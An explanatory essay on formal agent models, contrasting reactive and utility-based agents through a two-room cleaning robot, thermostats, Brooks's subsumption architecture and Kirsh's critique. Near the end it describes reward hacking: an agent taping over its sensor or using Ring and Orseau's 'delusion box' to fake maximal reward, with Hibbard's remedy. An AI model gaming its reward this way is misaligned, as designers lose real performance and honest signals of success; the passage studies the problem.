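# Utility-Based Agents and Reactive Agents in Formal Models of Agency

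## How formal models describe an agent and its environment

Most formal models in agent foundations and decision theory describe an agent that receives information and performs actions, and an environment that changes under those actions and supplies the next piece of information. This picture is appealing largely because it fits thermostats, chess programs, animals and firms. The models differ in how they describe the agent. Some specify a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. Others specify a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and describe the agent as choosing whatever leads to the highest expected utility. These may be two kinds of agent, or two descriptions that can fit the same agent. Deciding which requires a vocabulary that distinguishes an agent's behaviour from the mechanism that produces it.

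Much of the vocabulary comes from artificial intelligence. In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. They grant that a pocket calculator qualifies, since it receives "2 + 2 =" and displays "4", but doubt that analysing it this way would teach anyone much about calculators. They use the term as a way of analysing systems, without claiming that the world divides into agents and non-agents.

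### The loop, in symbols

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave this picture an exact form. Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the environment is in a state X(t), a full description of how things stand. The agent receives a percept O(t), meaning whatever information reaches it at that step, and performs an action A(t). An environment consists of a set of possible states, a starting state X₀ and two functions:

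X(t+1) = fₑ(A(t), X(t))

O(t) = fₚ(X(t))

The transition function fₑ determines the next state from the current state and the action. The perceptual filter fₚ determines the percept from the current state. It may lose information, so two different states can produce the same percept.

The agent's side needs only one function. Write Oᵗ for the percept history, all the percepts from step 0 up to and including step t. (Strictly, Russell and Subramanian call this a prefix and keep "history" for the sequence that runs on for ever.) An agent function f gives an action for every percept history:

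A(t) = f(Oᵗ)

Slides such as the University of Maryland's *Intelligent Agents* (2010) write the same function as f: P* → A, where P* is the set of percept histories and A is the set of actions. In both notations, f may use the agent's whole percept history but nothing else. It cannot use future percepts, and it can use parts of the state hidden by fₚ only as far as earlier percepts reveal them. The action may be a null action, for instance while the agent is still working out what to do.

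An agent function is an abstract object, a (usually enormous) list of what to do when. Something physical has to produce it, and here the model adds two more parts. The architecture M is the machine. The agent program l is the code that runs on it, and this code has an internal state I(t), its memory, which starts at some value i₀. In a single time step the machine does this:

⟨I(t+1), A(t)⟩ = M(l, I(t), O(t))

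M takes the program, the current contents of memory and the current percept, and returns new contents of memory and an action. The program receives only the latest percept, not the percept history, so an earlier percept can affect what M returns only if the program has stored some trace of it in I(t).

An agent's internal state lets it respond differently to the same percept. *Agent Design Space*, on artint.info, describes a thermostat with two internal states, off and heating, in an environment that is cold, comfortable or hot. The thermostat switches to heating when the room is cold, switches to off when it is hot, and keeps its current state when it is comfortable. In a comfortable room, the heater may therefore be on or off, depending on the state the thermostat was already in.

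But where that memory sits depends partly on how the modeller chooses to define the agent's actions. In one problem from AIMA Exercises' *Intelligent Agents*, a companion to the textbook, students identify the agent type of a thermostat that turns a furnace on at 3 degrees below the setting and off at 3 degrees above. If the possible actions are "switch on", "switch off" and "leave alone", the furnace's switch, which is part of the environment, stores whether the furnace is on, and the program needs no memory. If the action at every step is instead "heat" or "do not heat", the program for the same thermostat has to store what it was doing before.

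What remains is to connect programs with agent functions. Start l on M with memory i₀, feed in each possible percept history one percept at a time, and write down the action at each step. The resulting map from histories to actions is the agent function that l implements on M:

f = Agent(l, M)

Each internal state comes from the previous one, so an action can depend only on the past. Agent takes two arguments, a program and a machine, so a program without a machine has no agent function.

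### A cleaner in two rooms

Suppose a cleaning robot works in two rooms, A on the left and B on the right. (Room A is unrelated to the action A(t).) At each step it perceives which room it is in and whether that room is clean or dirty, so there are four possible percepts: [A, clean], [A, dirty], [B, clean] and [B, dirty]. Its possible actions are Left, Right, Suck and Wait. Going Left from A or Right from B leaves it where it is.

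The agent earns 10 points for cleaning a dirty room. It loses 1 point for every Left or Right move, even when a wall blocks it, while waiting and sucking at a clean floor don't change the score. After each action, each room that is clean at that moment becomes dirty with probability 0.05, independently of the other.

The environment has eight states, since the cleaner is in one of two rooms and each room is clean or dirty. The filter fₚ always omits the condition of the other room, so there are only four percepts, and each matches two states.

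Russell and Norvig use a simpler version. Their cleaner scores one point per clean square per time step over 1,000 steps, loses no points for moving, and works in a world where clean squares stay clean. Variants in the AIMA Exercises deduct a point for each movement, or give each clean square a 10% chance per step of becoming dirty. Russell and Norvig also warn against awarding points for dirt removed, because an agent could then collect points by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up. That can't happen here, because none of the four actions makes a room dirty. Whoever judges the cleaner does the scoring, and nothing in the set-up so far makes it part of the program.

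The equations above determine the next state with certainty, but dirt falls on these rooms at random. Russell and Subramanian say that their definitions extend to the random case, though the exposition becomes more complicated. They also allow a designer to face a set of environments with a probability for each, which is enough here. Each environment in the set can fix in advance, for every room and every step, whether dirt falls if the room is clean, and the state can include a clock so that fₑ can look this up. Each environment is then deterministic, and the only randomness is in which environment the cleaner faces.

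Russell and Norvig use a simple agent function that selects Suck if the current room is dirty and otherwise sends the agent to the other room. Here are three steps of one possible history.

| Step t | State X(t) | Percept O(t) | Action A(t) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cleaner in A; A dirty, B clean | [A, dirty] | Suck | +10 |
| 1 | cleaner in A; both clean | [A, clean] | Right | −1 |
| 2 | cleaner in B; A clean, B dirty | [B, dirty] | Suck | +10 |

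At step 1 the cleaner had no way of perceiving B. It went there because the function gives Right for [A, clean], and dirt happened to fall in B before it arrived. The total is 19 points, and most of the credit goes to luck. B had two chances to become dirty, after step 0 and after step 1, so a cleaner that finds A still clean at step 1 and leaves for B finds dirt there with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If it leaves for B and finds no dirt, the third percept is [B, clean], the cleaner turns round at the cost of another point, and the total is 8. (With probability 0.05, A becomes dirty again straight after step 0. The cleaner then sucks in A a second time and is still there at step 2.)

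By step 2 the percept history is ([A, dirty], [A, clean], [B, dirty]), and the action depends only on the last entry. Many other agent functions also depend on earlier entries. One returns Wait for [A, clean] if the cleaner left B clean a step or two ago, and Right if its last visit to B was long ago.

### One agent function, many programs

The shortest program for the cleaner in the table has three lines and needs no memory: if dirty, Suck; else if in A, go Right; else if in B, go Left.

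A lookup table could produce the same behavior as the short rule. This program adds each new percept to a stored list, finds the row for that whole list, and returns the action in that row. It needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 rows to cover three steps, compared with three lines for the short rule.

A third program works by calculation. Put it in Russell and Norvig's tamer world, give it a map of the two squares and their scoring, and let it work out the expected score of each available action before it moves. Russell and Norvig claim that in this world no agent has a higher expected score than the three-line rule. If they are right, the calculating program will choose exactly as the rule does on every history that the cleaner can meet there, provided that it settles ties the rule's way. (There are many ties. Once both squares are clean, nothing the cleaner does makes any difference to the score.)

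The same thing happens outside robotics. Engineers and schoolchildren once looked up square roots in printed tables, and Russell and Norvig point out that a five-line program for Newton's method, running on a calculator, has replaced those tables. For the same input, the program gives the same output to the precision of the tables, but it gets there by an entirely different process.

An agent function covers every percept history, including those that never occur, so two programs implement the same agent function only if they agree on all of them. *The Vacuum World*, a code notebook that accompanies the textbook, gives a table for the two-room cleaner with just ten rows. The table has no row for a cleaner that finds A clean and then B clean, where the three-line rule returns Left. The table and the rule therefore implement different agent functions, although they behave identically for a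 while if the dirt starts in certain places. If two programs differ only on histories that a given environment never produces, they have different agent functions but always behave identically in that environment.

The agent function also depends on the machine. Suppose that the calculating program, on a slow machine, needs two time steps to reach a decision. In a dirty room A it then produces a null action at step 0 and sucks only at step 1, whereas the three-line rule on the same machine sucks at once, so their agent functions differ. On a machine twice as fast, the calculation finishes within one step, and the two programs can again have the same agent function. Doubling the machine's speed while keeping the program fixed can therefore change the agent function, which answers a question in the AIMA Exercises. Russell and Subramanian observe that an action need not be a response to the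 percept just before it, since a slow program may still be reacting to something much earlier. It also follows that a given machine may have no program that produces a given agent function on time. The functions for which it does have one are its feasible agent functions.

What an agent does and how it does it are separate questions, and evidence about one may not answer the other. To learn the agent function f, an experimenter could in principle try every percept history up to some length and record the action each time, repeating each trial many times if the agent randomises. Even a complete record would not show whether the agent runs three lines of code, a table or a calculation. The agent function alone does not identify the program, although knowing the machine's speed and memory may rule some programs out.

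Russell and Subramanian deliberately start from an agent's behaviour, so what counts first is "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". One reason is that planning and reasoning are then treated as means of finding the right action, and their use must be justified. Another is that the definition stays neutral towards researchers such as Agre, Chapman and Brooks, who held that systems can do the right thing without them. That neutrality seems sensible, but it means that a claim about what an agent computes, for example that it predicts the results of its actions, needs support from something other than the agent function f.

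### The textbook series of designs

Russell and Norvig's series of agent programs has become the standard introduction to the subject. A simple reflex agent chooses its action from the current percept alone, using condition-action rules such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". A model-based reflex agent also keeps an internal state, which uses a model of how the world changes to track what the agent cannot currently perceive. It still chooses its action by applying rules to its picture of the present. A goal-based agent adds a description of desirable situations and considers which actions would lead to one. A utility-based agent replaces the yes-or-no goal with a utility function, so it can prefer a quick, safe route to a slow one when both reach the destination, and can weigh the value of an outcome against its probability.

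The series classifies agent programs by what they contain and compute, not by the agent functions they implement. The names suggest otherwise, and people often confuse the two when they say things like "a reflex agent could never do that." Lecture notes from UMBC order the series from simple to complex and put table-driven agents at the bottom, as type 0. Yet a table with one row per percept history can reproduce everything the utility-based program at the top does, for as many steps as its rows cover. The order therefore cannot be a ranking of behaviours.

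artint.info does without a single line and sorts designs along ten dimensions, which include how far ahead the agent plans and whether it takes its own computational limits into account. Some of the dimensions concern the agent's situation more than its code, such as whether it can tell the state of the world from its stimuli. The planning dimension, though, separates programs in the same way as the textbook series. In Russell and Norvig's two squares, the three-line rule is a non-planning agent and the calculating program plans over a finite horizon, and both clean the same squares in the same order.

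## What makes an agent reactive

People call the three-line cleaning rule reactive for two reasons. Its action depends only on the current percept, and it never works out what an action would lead to. Because both are true of this rule, the example doesn't show which one "reactive" means. Only one may be true of other agents, and well-known sources switch between the two meanings without saying so.

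A reactive agent, in the sense that matters for a comparison with utility-based agents, is one whose program has no lookahead. The program applies fixed rules and doesn't predict or compare the outcomes of its actions, but it may store information about what has happened so far. Lookahead is a property of the program, so it is separate from whether the agent function is a memoryless rule, meaning one that depends only on the current percept.

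### Formal definitions

Genesereth and Nilsson's textbook *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) divides simple agents into tropistic and hysteretic ones. The first name comes from tropism, the tendency of a plant to turn towards light. If S is the set of environment states, P the set of percepts and A the set of actions, two functions describe a tropistic agent:

see: S → P

action: P → A

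Here "see" is the perceptual filter fₚ under another name. A hysteretic agent also has an internal state from a set I, and its functions are:

internal: I × P → I

action: I × P → A

The first updates the internal state after each percept, and the second chooses an action from the internal state and the percept together.

Michael Wooldridge builds on this model in a chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*. His "standard agent" chooses actions based on the whole sequence of environment states so far. His "purely reactive" agent ignores the past, and he writes it as action: S → A. Every purely reactive agent has an equivalent standard agent, but the reverse is not generally true.

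Taken literally, S → A lets an agent respond to facts it can't perceive, because S includes those facts. In one of Wooldridge's examples, a thermostat's environment has four states, which differ in whether the room temperature is OK and whether John Major is Prime Minister. A function from S to A could turn the heating on whenever Major was in office. Wooldridge then adds the function "see", which gives the thermostat one percept for both cold states and another for both comfortable ones, so it can no longer respond to who is Prime Minister. Its action now depends only on its percept (P → A), as a tropistic agent's does.

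Tropistic and purely reactive agents therefore follow memoryless rules. Neither definition rules out lookahead, since a program could compute P → A by searching through possible futures from scratch at every step. The definition of a hysteretic agent is even less restrictive, since the agent's internal state could be a single bit or a detailed world model. The cleaner can illustrate all four combinations.

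| | Action depends on the current percept alone | Action also depends on earlier percepts |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicts no outcomes | The three-line cleaning rule | A rule that leaves a clean room only after ten steps there |
| Program predicts and compares outcomes | A program that works out the expected score of each action from the current percept, then forgets everything | A program that tracks how long B has gone unvisited and estimates the chance of dirt there |

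Both programs in the top row are reactive agents.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh considered defining "situation-determined" actions as those fixed by the situation and the agent's inner state together. That definition would cover nearly everything any agent does, so he instead required that the action not need reasoning. This seems right, because a definition that allows internal state can exclude planners only by restricting what the program does with that state.

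### Four rules for the cleaner

A reactive program for the cleaner can have one rule for each percept:

1. If the percept is [A, dirty], Suck.
2. If the percept is [B, dirty], Suck.
3. If the percept is [A, clean], go Right.
4. If the percept is [B, clean], go Left.

These rules implement the same agent function as the three-line version. Exactly one of them applies at any step, so their order doesn't matter. Order does matter in the three-line version, because "if in A, go Right" also applies when room A is dirty. The cleaner stays to clean only because the Suck rule comes first.

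None of the four rules mentions points. Yet rule 3 gives up a point immediately for the sake of dirt that may or may not be in B. An agent that looked only at the score for the current step would choose Wait. Wooldridge lists it as an unsolved problem of purely reactive agents that they must take a "short term" view, because they decide from local information. Rule 3 suggests that this is too strong. The program doesn't consider the future, but its author could, and did. (How many points the cleaner loses because it can't remember its last visit to B is a separate question.)

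### Hard cases

Wooldridge's thermostat turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if the temperature is OK. It follows a memoryless rule. The earlier thermostat, which has two internal states (off and heating), is a hysteretic agent. Neither thermostat predicts anything, so both are reactive agents.

*Agents*, a page on artint.info, describes a thermostat as having embedded preferences, such as keeping people at a pleasant temperature, that it arguably doesn't know about. The thermostat is still reactive, because its designer used these preferences to choose the rules and the device itself never uses them.

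The Sphex wasp is a harder case. A female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. Jean-Henri Fabre, a nineteenth-century French naturalist, moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inside. The wasp came out, brought the cricket back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre did this some forty times, with the same result each time.

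A memoryless rule in which a cricket at the entrance triggers an inspection cannot explain the wasp's behavior. Under that rule, an undisturbed wasp would never stop inspecting, because it finds the cricket at the entrance every time it comes out. Either coming out of the burrow produces a different percept from arriving at it, or the wasp retains some trace of having just inspected, and fetching the cricket erases that trace. In the second case the wasp has a memory, though it may still be a reactive agent.

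Fabre moved a wasp's cricket away from the burrow entrance about forty times while the wasp was inside, and each time it brought the cricket back and went in alone again. These repetitions don't establish that the wasp is a reactive agent. A wasp that compared outcomes would do the same if its world model treated every interruption as a new danger to the burrow. Fabre also found wasps elsewhere that pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, which retellings often leave out. Those wasps' behavior must have depended on the earlier rounds.

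Suppose a cleaner has a step counter. It sucks in a dirty room and waits in a clean one, except that at every tenth step it leaves a clean room for the other. The percept [A, clean] leads to Wait at step 9 and Right at step 10, so the agent function is not a memoryless rule. However, the counter depends only on how many percepts the cleaner has received, not what they were. If the cleaner's sensors could read a clock, the time would be part of the percept and the same behaviour would need no memory. This is a reason not to define "reactive" by memory, since that definition would count the cleaner as reactive only with the clock, even though its program predicts nothing in either case.

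Finally, suppose that someone trains a neural network to choose actions and then fixes its weights. At each step the network takes in the current percept, passes it through its layers once and puts out an action. It keeps nothing between steps, so its agent function is a memoryless rule. (If the designer feeds in the last ten percepts together, the function depends on all ten.)

It is much less clear whether the network is a reactive agent. Nobody programmed it to search, but someone may have trained it to copy a planner's choices. Training could have produced layers that work out the consequences of a few actions before the final layer selects one, or something closer to a long list of associations. To find out, someone has to examine the computation inside the network.

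### Brooks, Agre and Chapman

In the 1980s some researchers began to build reactive agents on purpose. They were rebelling against symbolic AI, which gave an agent a description of the world in logical formulae and had it derive the best action from them. Wooldridge points out that the action a program derives is the best one for the world as it was when the proof began. If the world changes faster than the program can reason, the proof may be useless. With full first-order logic, a standard language for such formulae, the proof procedure may never finish.

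The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed doing without a central description of the world. His subsumption architecture splits control into layers, each with its own task, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. Each layer connects sensing directly to action, and all the layers run at once. When two layers send signals for different actions, fixed wiring lets one signal suppress the other.

In Wooldridge's formal version, a behaviour is a pair (c, a), where c is a set of percepts and a is an action, and it fires when the current percept is in c. A fixed ordering determines which behaviours inhibit which, and the agent performs the action of the firing behaviour that no other firing behaviour inhibits. Lower layers inhibit higher ones in this version, whereas in Brooks's robots a higher layer could override a lower one. Choosing an action takes at most on the order of n² operations, where n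 is the number of behaviours or the number of percepts, whichever is larger. In dedicated hardware, the time is constant.

This formal agent is a memoryless rule, but Brooks's robots had some memory. He built their layers from finite state machines, which have a fixed and usually small number of internal states, so a layer could respond differently to the same percept depending on its current state. "Reactive" therefore doesn't mean "without memory" when it describes these robots, as it does in the formal model.

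Although Kirsh is a critic, he gives a sympathetic account of the idea. A robot that can look again can use the world as its memory instead of storing what it saw, and it doesn't need a full picture of the scene. In a robot that collects drink cans, the module that moves the hand can take over when the image stops moving and a streak of red appears, and no part of the robot has to identify a can. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) also argued that AI had borrowed its picture of thought from the standard design of computers, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

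Luc Steels applied the architecture to an imagined expedition in which robots collect rock samples on a distant planet. The samples lie in clusters, the robots have no detailed map, and hills prevent them from sending each other messages. A radio signal from the mothership gets weaker with distance, so a robot can head for home by moving towards the stronger signal. Each robot also carries radioactive crumbs and follows six rules, which Wooldridge lists in order of priority:

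1. If there is an obstacle, change direction.
2. If carrying samples at the base, drop them.
3. If carrying samples elsewhere, drop two crumbs and head for the base.
4. If there is a sample, pick it up.
5. If there are crumbs, pick up one and head away from the base.
6. Otherwise, move at random.

A robot following a trail outwards removes one crumb at each place, and a robot returning with a sample adds two. The trail to a rich site therefore grows, while the trail to an exhausted one fades after a few trips that find nothing. The crumbs mark the way to the rocks, so no robot needs to remember where they are. According to Wooldridge, Steels showed that this scheme performs near-optimally in many situations. Wooldridge also warns that designers have to find such rules by trial and error, and that with many layers (he puts the practical limit at about ten) the interactions become too complex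 to understand.

Philip Agre and David Chapman reached a similar position with Pengi (1987), a program that played a video game in which a penguin had to avoid bees and could crush them with sliding blocks of ice. Pengi used what Agre and Chapman called deictic representations, which pick things out by their relation to the agent and its current activity, for example "the bee that is chasing me now". A conventional program would instead give each bee a name, such as Bee-21, and keep track of it. With deictic representations, one rule about the bee chasing the penguin can apply to any bee in the game, and the program need not establish whether it is the same bee as a moment ago. The network that chose Pengi's actions had no memory, though Pengi's visual system could keep markers on objects on the screen.

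### Kirsh's objection and the replies

Kirsh agrees that this approach works for many tasks, and gives the jigsaw puzzle as an example. A player can tell from the shapes of the pieces whether one fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player does not need to look ahead.

But many tasks are unlike jigsaws, and some require an agent to predict what other agents will do or take precautions against something no sensor can yet detect. Following a new recipe means applying instructions written from no particular point of view. Wrapping a parcel means working out how much paper to use, and conversation is hardly a response to a stimulus. Kirsh grants that simple control systems could pour and stir the tea at a tea party, but they couldn't work out how many cups to bring.

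Kirsh claims that these tasks require concepts, which an agent can combine and apply to cases that aren't in front of it. An agent with the concept "red" can consider that an apple might be red, or that paint might be. He means more than representations in the loose sense, which Brooks's robots already have. Their wires carry signals that vary with things in the world, such as edges.

He thinks adding internal state helps only up to a point. A finite state machine can cope with a future that is a simple function of the present. But if the same present could lead to several outcomes that call for different actions, the agent has to weigh them. He makes a similar point about desires. A robot at the refrigerator could act on its strongest desire, which works when it is choosing between food and drink but works badly when the choice is between an unappetising breakfast now and a voucher for a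 five-course lunch.

A big enough table of responses could still produce the right behaviour. Kirsh notes that a table matching the shapes of objects to grips would also have to cover hardness, smoothness and weight, which would make it enormous. He also argues that if a machine had a vast set of prepared responses to failure, they would have come from a designer "who used concepts and compiled his answer to hide the systematicity".

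This is the best argument in the paper because it applies even if the reactive program behaves perfectly. It concerns the program's size and where its rules come from. Kirsh's argument about how often people need concepts is weaker. Brooks had estimated that 97% of human activity does without representation, and Kirsh concedes that the true share depends on how one counts abilities. He also admits that nobody can determine whether recall is too slow for most actions without knowing how long a given creature takes to recall something.

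Brooks replied that he had never ruled out all representation. Anna Jordanous's history of the debate, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), quotes his complaint that critics often read him that way. He rejected the general-purpose world descriptions of symbolic AI but accepted partial models that serve a particular task, such as a map for navigation. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, goes further and finds as much or as little representation in Brooks's systems as in traditional AI. Müller sees the rejection of central control as their distinctive feature, and argues that the belief that intelligence needs representation rests on an assumption that it needs a central controller.

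Kirsh also doubted that agents of this kind could take advice. Chapman's later program Sonja (1991) accepted instructions from a person while it played a video game, and interpreted them in terms of what was on the screen. This is a counterexample, but a limited one, because the game supplied most of the context that the advice left out.

Given these replies, representation is a poor test of whether an agent is reactive. One robot might use a map to look up its position and apply the rule for that place, while another might use the same map to compare several routes before it moves, and only the second has lookahead.

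### Reactive planning

Reactive planning, a term from the 1980s, kept stored plans but stopped treating them as sequences to carry out from beginning to end. For a cleaner in a dirty room A, a conventional planner might produce the sequence Suck, Right, Suck. If new dirt falls in A just after the first Suck, a program that follows this sequence still moves to room B. A reactive plan consists of conditions, actions and priorities. At every step, the program checks the conditions against the current situation and returns one action. Although this is called planning, the program usually does no search while it runs.

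Suppose the cleaner has two such plans, Patrol and Rest. Patrol consists of the four rules. Rest has the same two Suck rules, but uses Wait in a clean room. The program switches from Patrol to Rest after finding both rooms clean on consecutive visits, and switches back ten steps later. The percept [A, clean] now leads to Right under Patrol and to Wait under Rest, so the program has to remember which plan is active and how long it has been active. It never estimates the chance of dirt in B, and it remains a reactive agent.

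A single flat list of rules can produce the same behaviour, but then each rule's condition has to include everything that separates its situation from the others. Grouping the rules into plans keeps the conditions short. Designers can arrange the plans in a hierarchy, or as a finite state machine in which each state runs its own short script until a condition triggers a switch to another state.

Bryson (2001), in *Intelligence by Design*, used reactive plans to choose between an agent's conflicting goals or behaviours, and separate modules with their own specialised representations for learning. She starts from the claim that all intelligence relies on search. An agent with limited resources will probably find the right action only if its search is already biased towards that action, and she argues that in artificial agents most of this bias comes from engineering. On this view, the designer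 does much of the searching before the agent starts to act, and a stored plan is one way to give the agent the result.

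## What makes an agent utility-based

A utility-based agent searches for the best action while it runs, rather than following a stored plan that its designer found by searching beforehand. Its program predicts what each available action could lead to, assigns a number to each possible result, and picks the action whose results score highest on average.

### The parts of the program

A utility-based agent program has a world model, a belief about the current state, a utility function and a rule for choosing actions. The two-room cleaner can have all four without becoming much more complicated.

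The program uses its world model to predict the effects of actions. The cleaner's model contains the rules of the two rooms, including the 5% chance per step that a clean room becomes dirty.

The belief covers whatever the current percept leaves out. A cleaner in room A can't perceive the floor of B, so its belief is a single number b, the probability that B is dirty. When the cleaner sees that B is clean, the program sets b to 0. After each later action, it replaces b with b + 0.05(1 − b), because B may already have been dirty and, if it wasn't, may have just become dirty.

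The utility function here copies the scoring, with 10 points for cleaning a dirty room and −1 for each move. To choose, the program works out the expected utility of every action a and takes the highest:

EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(w) U(w)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes w. Pₐ(w) is the probability of w if the agent does a, and U(w) is the utility of w. An outcome with utility 10 and probability 0.1 contributes 1 to the sum.

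Some writers reserve the word "agent" for systems of this kind. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a world model, use it to evaluate its possible actions, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility. On their account, the agent makes a copy of its world model for each action and models itself performing that action in the copy. This excludes thermostats, which Russell and Norvig's broad definition includes. Adlam and colleagues grant that people rarely calculate precisely, and call the expected utility formula an unrealistic idealisation of how a real agent thinks.

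Decision theorists disagree about what Pₐ(w) should be when an action is evidence about something it can't affect. The standard case is the Newcomb problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out. A predictor who is usually right offers an agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, which contains $1 million only if she predicted that the agent would leave the open box behind. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities and recommends taking only the closed box, since agents who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and the open box always adds $1,000. The cleaner never faces this problem, because while it is in A, dirt falls in B with the same probability whatever it does.

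### The cleaner's calculation

Suppose the cleaner is in A, which is clean, and B was clean when it last looked. Let k be the number of steps from that look until it would arrive back in B, including the crossing. B will have had k chances to become dirty, so the cleaner will find dirt there with probability p = 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Crossing now is worth 10p − 1 points, and the program counts waiting as 0.

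| k | Probability p that B is dirty | Value of crossing, 10p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0975 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.1426 | +0.426 |
| 4 | 0.1855 | +0.855 |

The lowest possible value is k = 2, when the cleaner turns round as soon as it reaches A. The program therefore waits one step and leaves at k = 3. The three-line rule always crosses at k = 2 and loses an average of 1/40 of a point each time.

If each move subtracted 2 points instead of 1, someone would have to change one number in the program's utility function, and the program would then leave at k = 5. A reactive program has no such number, so its author would have to redo the calculation and rewrite the rules.

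This comparison looks only one visit ahead. It is between crossing now and not crossing at all, and it leaves out crossing later, when the same 1-point move would be more likely to lead to dirt. A cleaner that never leaves A finds new dirt there on 5% of its steps, which is worth 0.5 points a step. One that leaves at k = 3 averages only about 0.48 in the long run, because a typical visit lasts two steps and earns just under 1 point after subtracting the point lost by moving. The reactive rule that leaves a clean room only after ten steps there averages about 0.78. So "utility-based" describes how a program chooses, and a utility-based program can still fall far short of maximising utility.

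To look further ahead, the program has to include its own later choices in the calculation. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general form:

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

Here h is the history of actions and percepts so far, ha is that history with action a added, and hao adds the percept o that follows. The world model supplies ρ(o | ha), the probability of that percept. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The first equation gives the value of a history, assuming the agent makes its best choice next, and the second averages over the percepts that might follow an action. Each equation uses the other, so the calculation branches until it reaches the last time step or the remaining utility is too heavily discounted to matter. The agent then performs the action with the highest v(ha). These equations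 have no separate term for beliefs because ρ already depends on the whole history.

Hibbard compares this to a chess game in which the agent and the environment take turns. The cleaner has four possible actions at each step, and each action can lead to two percepts, because the cleaner knows which room it will be in but not whether that room will be dirty. This gives eight branches per step and over a billion after ten steps. Hibbard's equations assume that the agent evaluates all of these branches within a single time step.

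### What a goal leaves out

A goal-based program also predicts the outcomes of its actions, but it only sorts them into those that reach the goal and those that don't. This amounts to a utility function with two values. If the cleaner's goal is for both rooms to be clean, the goal alone doesn't determine whether a 9.75% chance of finding dirt justifies losing a point to move.

Goals can also conflict, as speed and safety do for a taxi. Russell and Norvig point out in *Intelligent Agents* that a utility function then determines how much of one to give up for the other.

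But they credit goal-based programs with much of the same flexibility. If it starts to rain, a taxi program with a world model can revise its estimate of how well the brakes work, and all the behaviour that depends on braking changes with it. The designer of a reflex taxi would have to rewrite many rules. This advantage comes from lookahead, so two grades of outcome are enough.

### Three places for a utility function

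The phrase "the agent's utility function" may refer to the designer's measure of success, something stored in the program, or part of an observer's account of the agent's behaviour. An agent can have any one of these without the others.

Russell and Subramanian put the utility function with the designer. Their function U gives a number to each state history, meaning the whole sequence of states that an environment goes through. An agent function f running in an environment E produces one such history, effects(f, E), so its value is:

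V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

If the designer faces a set of environments with a probability for each, the value of f is the probability-weighted average of these numbers. They call an agent perfectly rational if its agent function has the highest possible value. U is external to both the agent and its environment. It defines the designer's problem, and a design may represent it but doesn't have to. For example, Russell and Norvig consider the three-line rule rational in their version of the two rooms, even though its program "has no idea what its utility function is".

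A utility-based program contains a utility function, which Russell and Norvig describe as an internalisation of the designer's measure. The function and the measure can differ, for example if a programmer forgets to include the penalty for moving. At k = 2, the cleaner's program would then value a crossing at +0.975 points, while the designer's measure would still put it at −0.025. The program would calculate correctly from the wrong function, and the cleaner would cross when waiting would score better by the designer's measure.

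An observer who can't see the code may also assign a utility function to the cleaner. Say the observer notices that it waits at k = 2 and crosses at k = 3. If it is comparing a single visit with waiting, cleaning a dirty room must be worth between about 7.0 and 10.3 times as much to it as avoiding a move. The true ratio of 10 falls in that range. But a reactive program with the instruction "wait one step, then cross" would leave the same record, and the observer's ratio would then correspond to nothing in the program. (An observer who may use any utility function at all can find one to fit any behaviour.)

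### States, percepts and histories

An agent's behavior also depends on what its utility function applies to. Suppose that moving carries no penalty and that one cleaner gets a point per step for each room that is clean. Its utility function is over states, and it has to check on B sooner or later, because it loses a point at every step while B is dirty. Another cleaner gets a point for each step at which it perceives a clean room. Its utility function is over percepts, and it does best by staying in A for good and cleaning up whatever falls there, because unseen dirt in B doesn't lower its score. If covering its dirt sensor with tape made every room appear clean, it would do better still.

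Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau put the tape into mathematical form as a "delusion box", which Hibbard discusses at length. The box changes the agent's percepts before they reach it, in whatever way the agent chooses. An agent whose reward is part of its percept can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, which is more than the real environment gives on average. Once the agent is confident enough that the box exists, using it has the higher expected utility. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with a goal defined by its percepts would also use the box, as would an agent that tries to predict its percepts, since the box can make them perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks percepts it can't predict would not use the box consistently.

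As a remedy, Hibbard defines utility over the states that the agent infers with its world model. The utility of a history is then the average utility of the hidden-state sequences that could have produced it, weighted by their probability under the model. A cleaner built this way could still consider taping over its sensor, but its model would predict that the room would stay dirty, so the plan would not increase its utility. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent earns utility by matching a variable that it never observes directly and has to infer from its percepts. If it altered those percepts, it would lose the evidence it needs to infer the variable.

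This seems right, although everything now depends on the agent's model. The agent still receives only percepts, so formally its utility remains a function of its history of actions and percepts. With a bad enough model, it could go back to using the tape. Russell and Norvig give designers similar advice for a simpler reason. If success depended on the agent's own opinion of its performance, the agent could succeed perfectly by deluding itself.

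Some preferences concern the course of events over time. Russell and Norvig compare a cleaner that does a mediocre job all the time with one that cleans energetically and then takes long breaks. Both can achieve the same average cleanliness, so adding up a cleanliness score for the state at each step can't distinguish them. A utility function over whole histories could favour the first cleaner, for example by deducting points for the longest time a room stayed dirty. An agent that maximised this function would avoid long breaks.

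Even the cleaner's usual scoring isn't strictly a function of where the cleaner is and which rooms are dirty. Going Left from A costs a point and Wait doesn't, though both leave the cleaner in A. The scoring can be written as a function of states only if the state includes something extra, such as a running score. Russell and Subramanian do something similar for a mail-sorting machine by dividing the state into a part that determines what happens next and a "value part" that records how well the sorting has gone.

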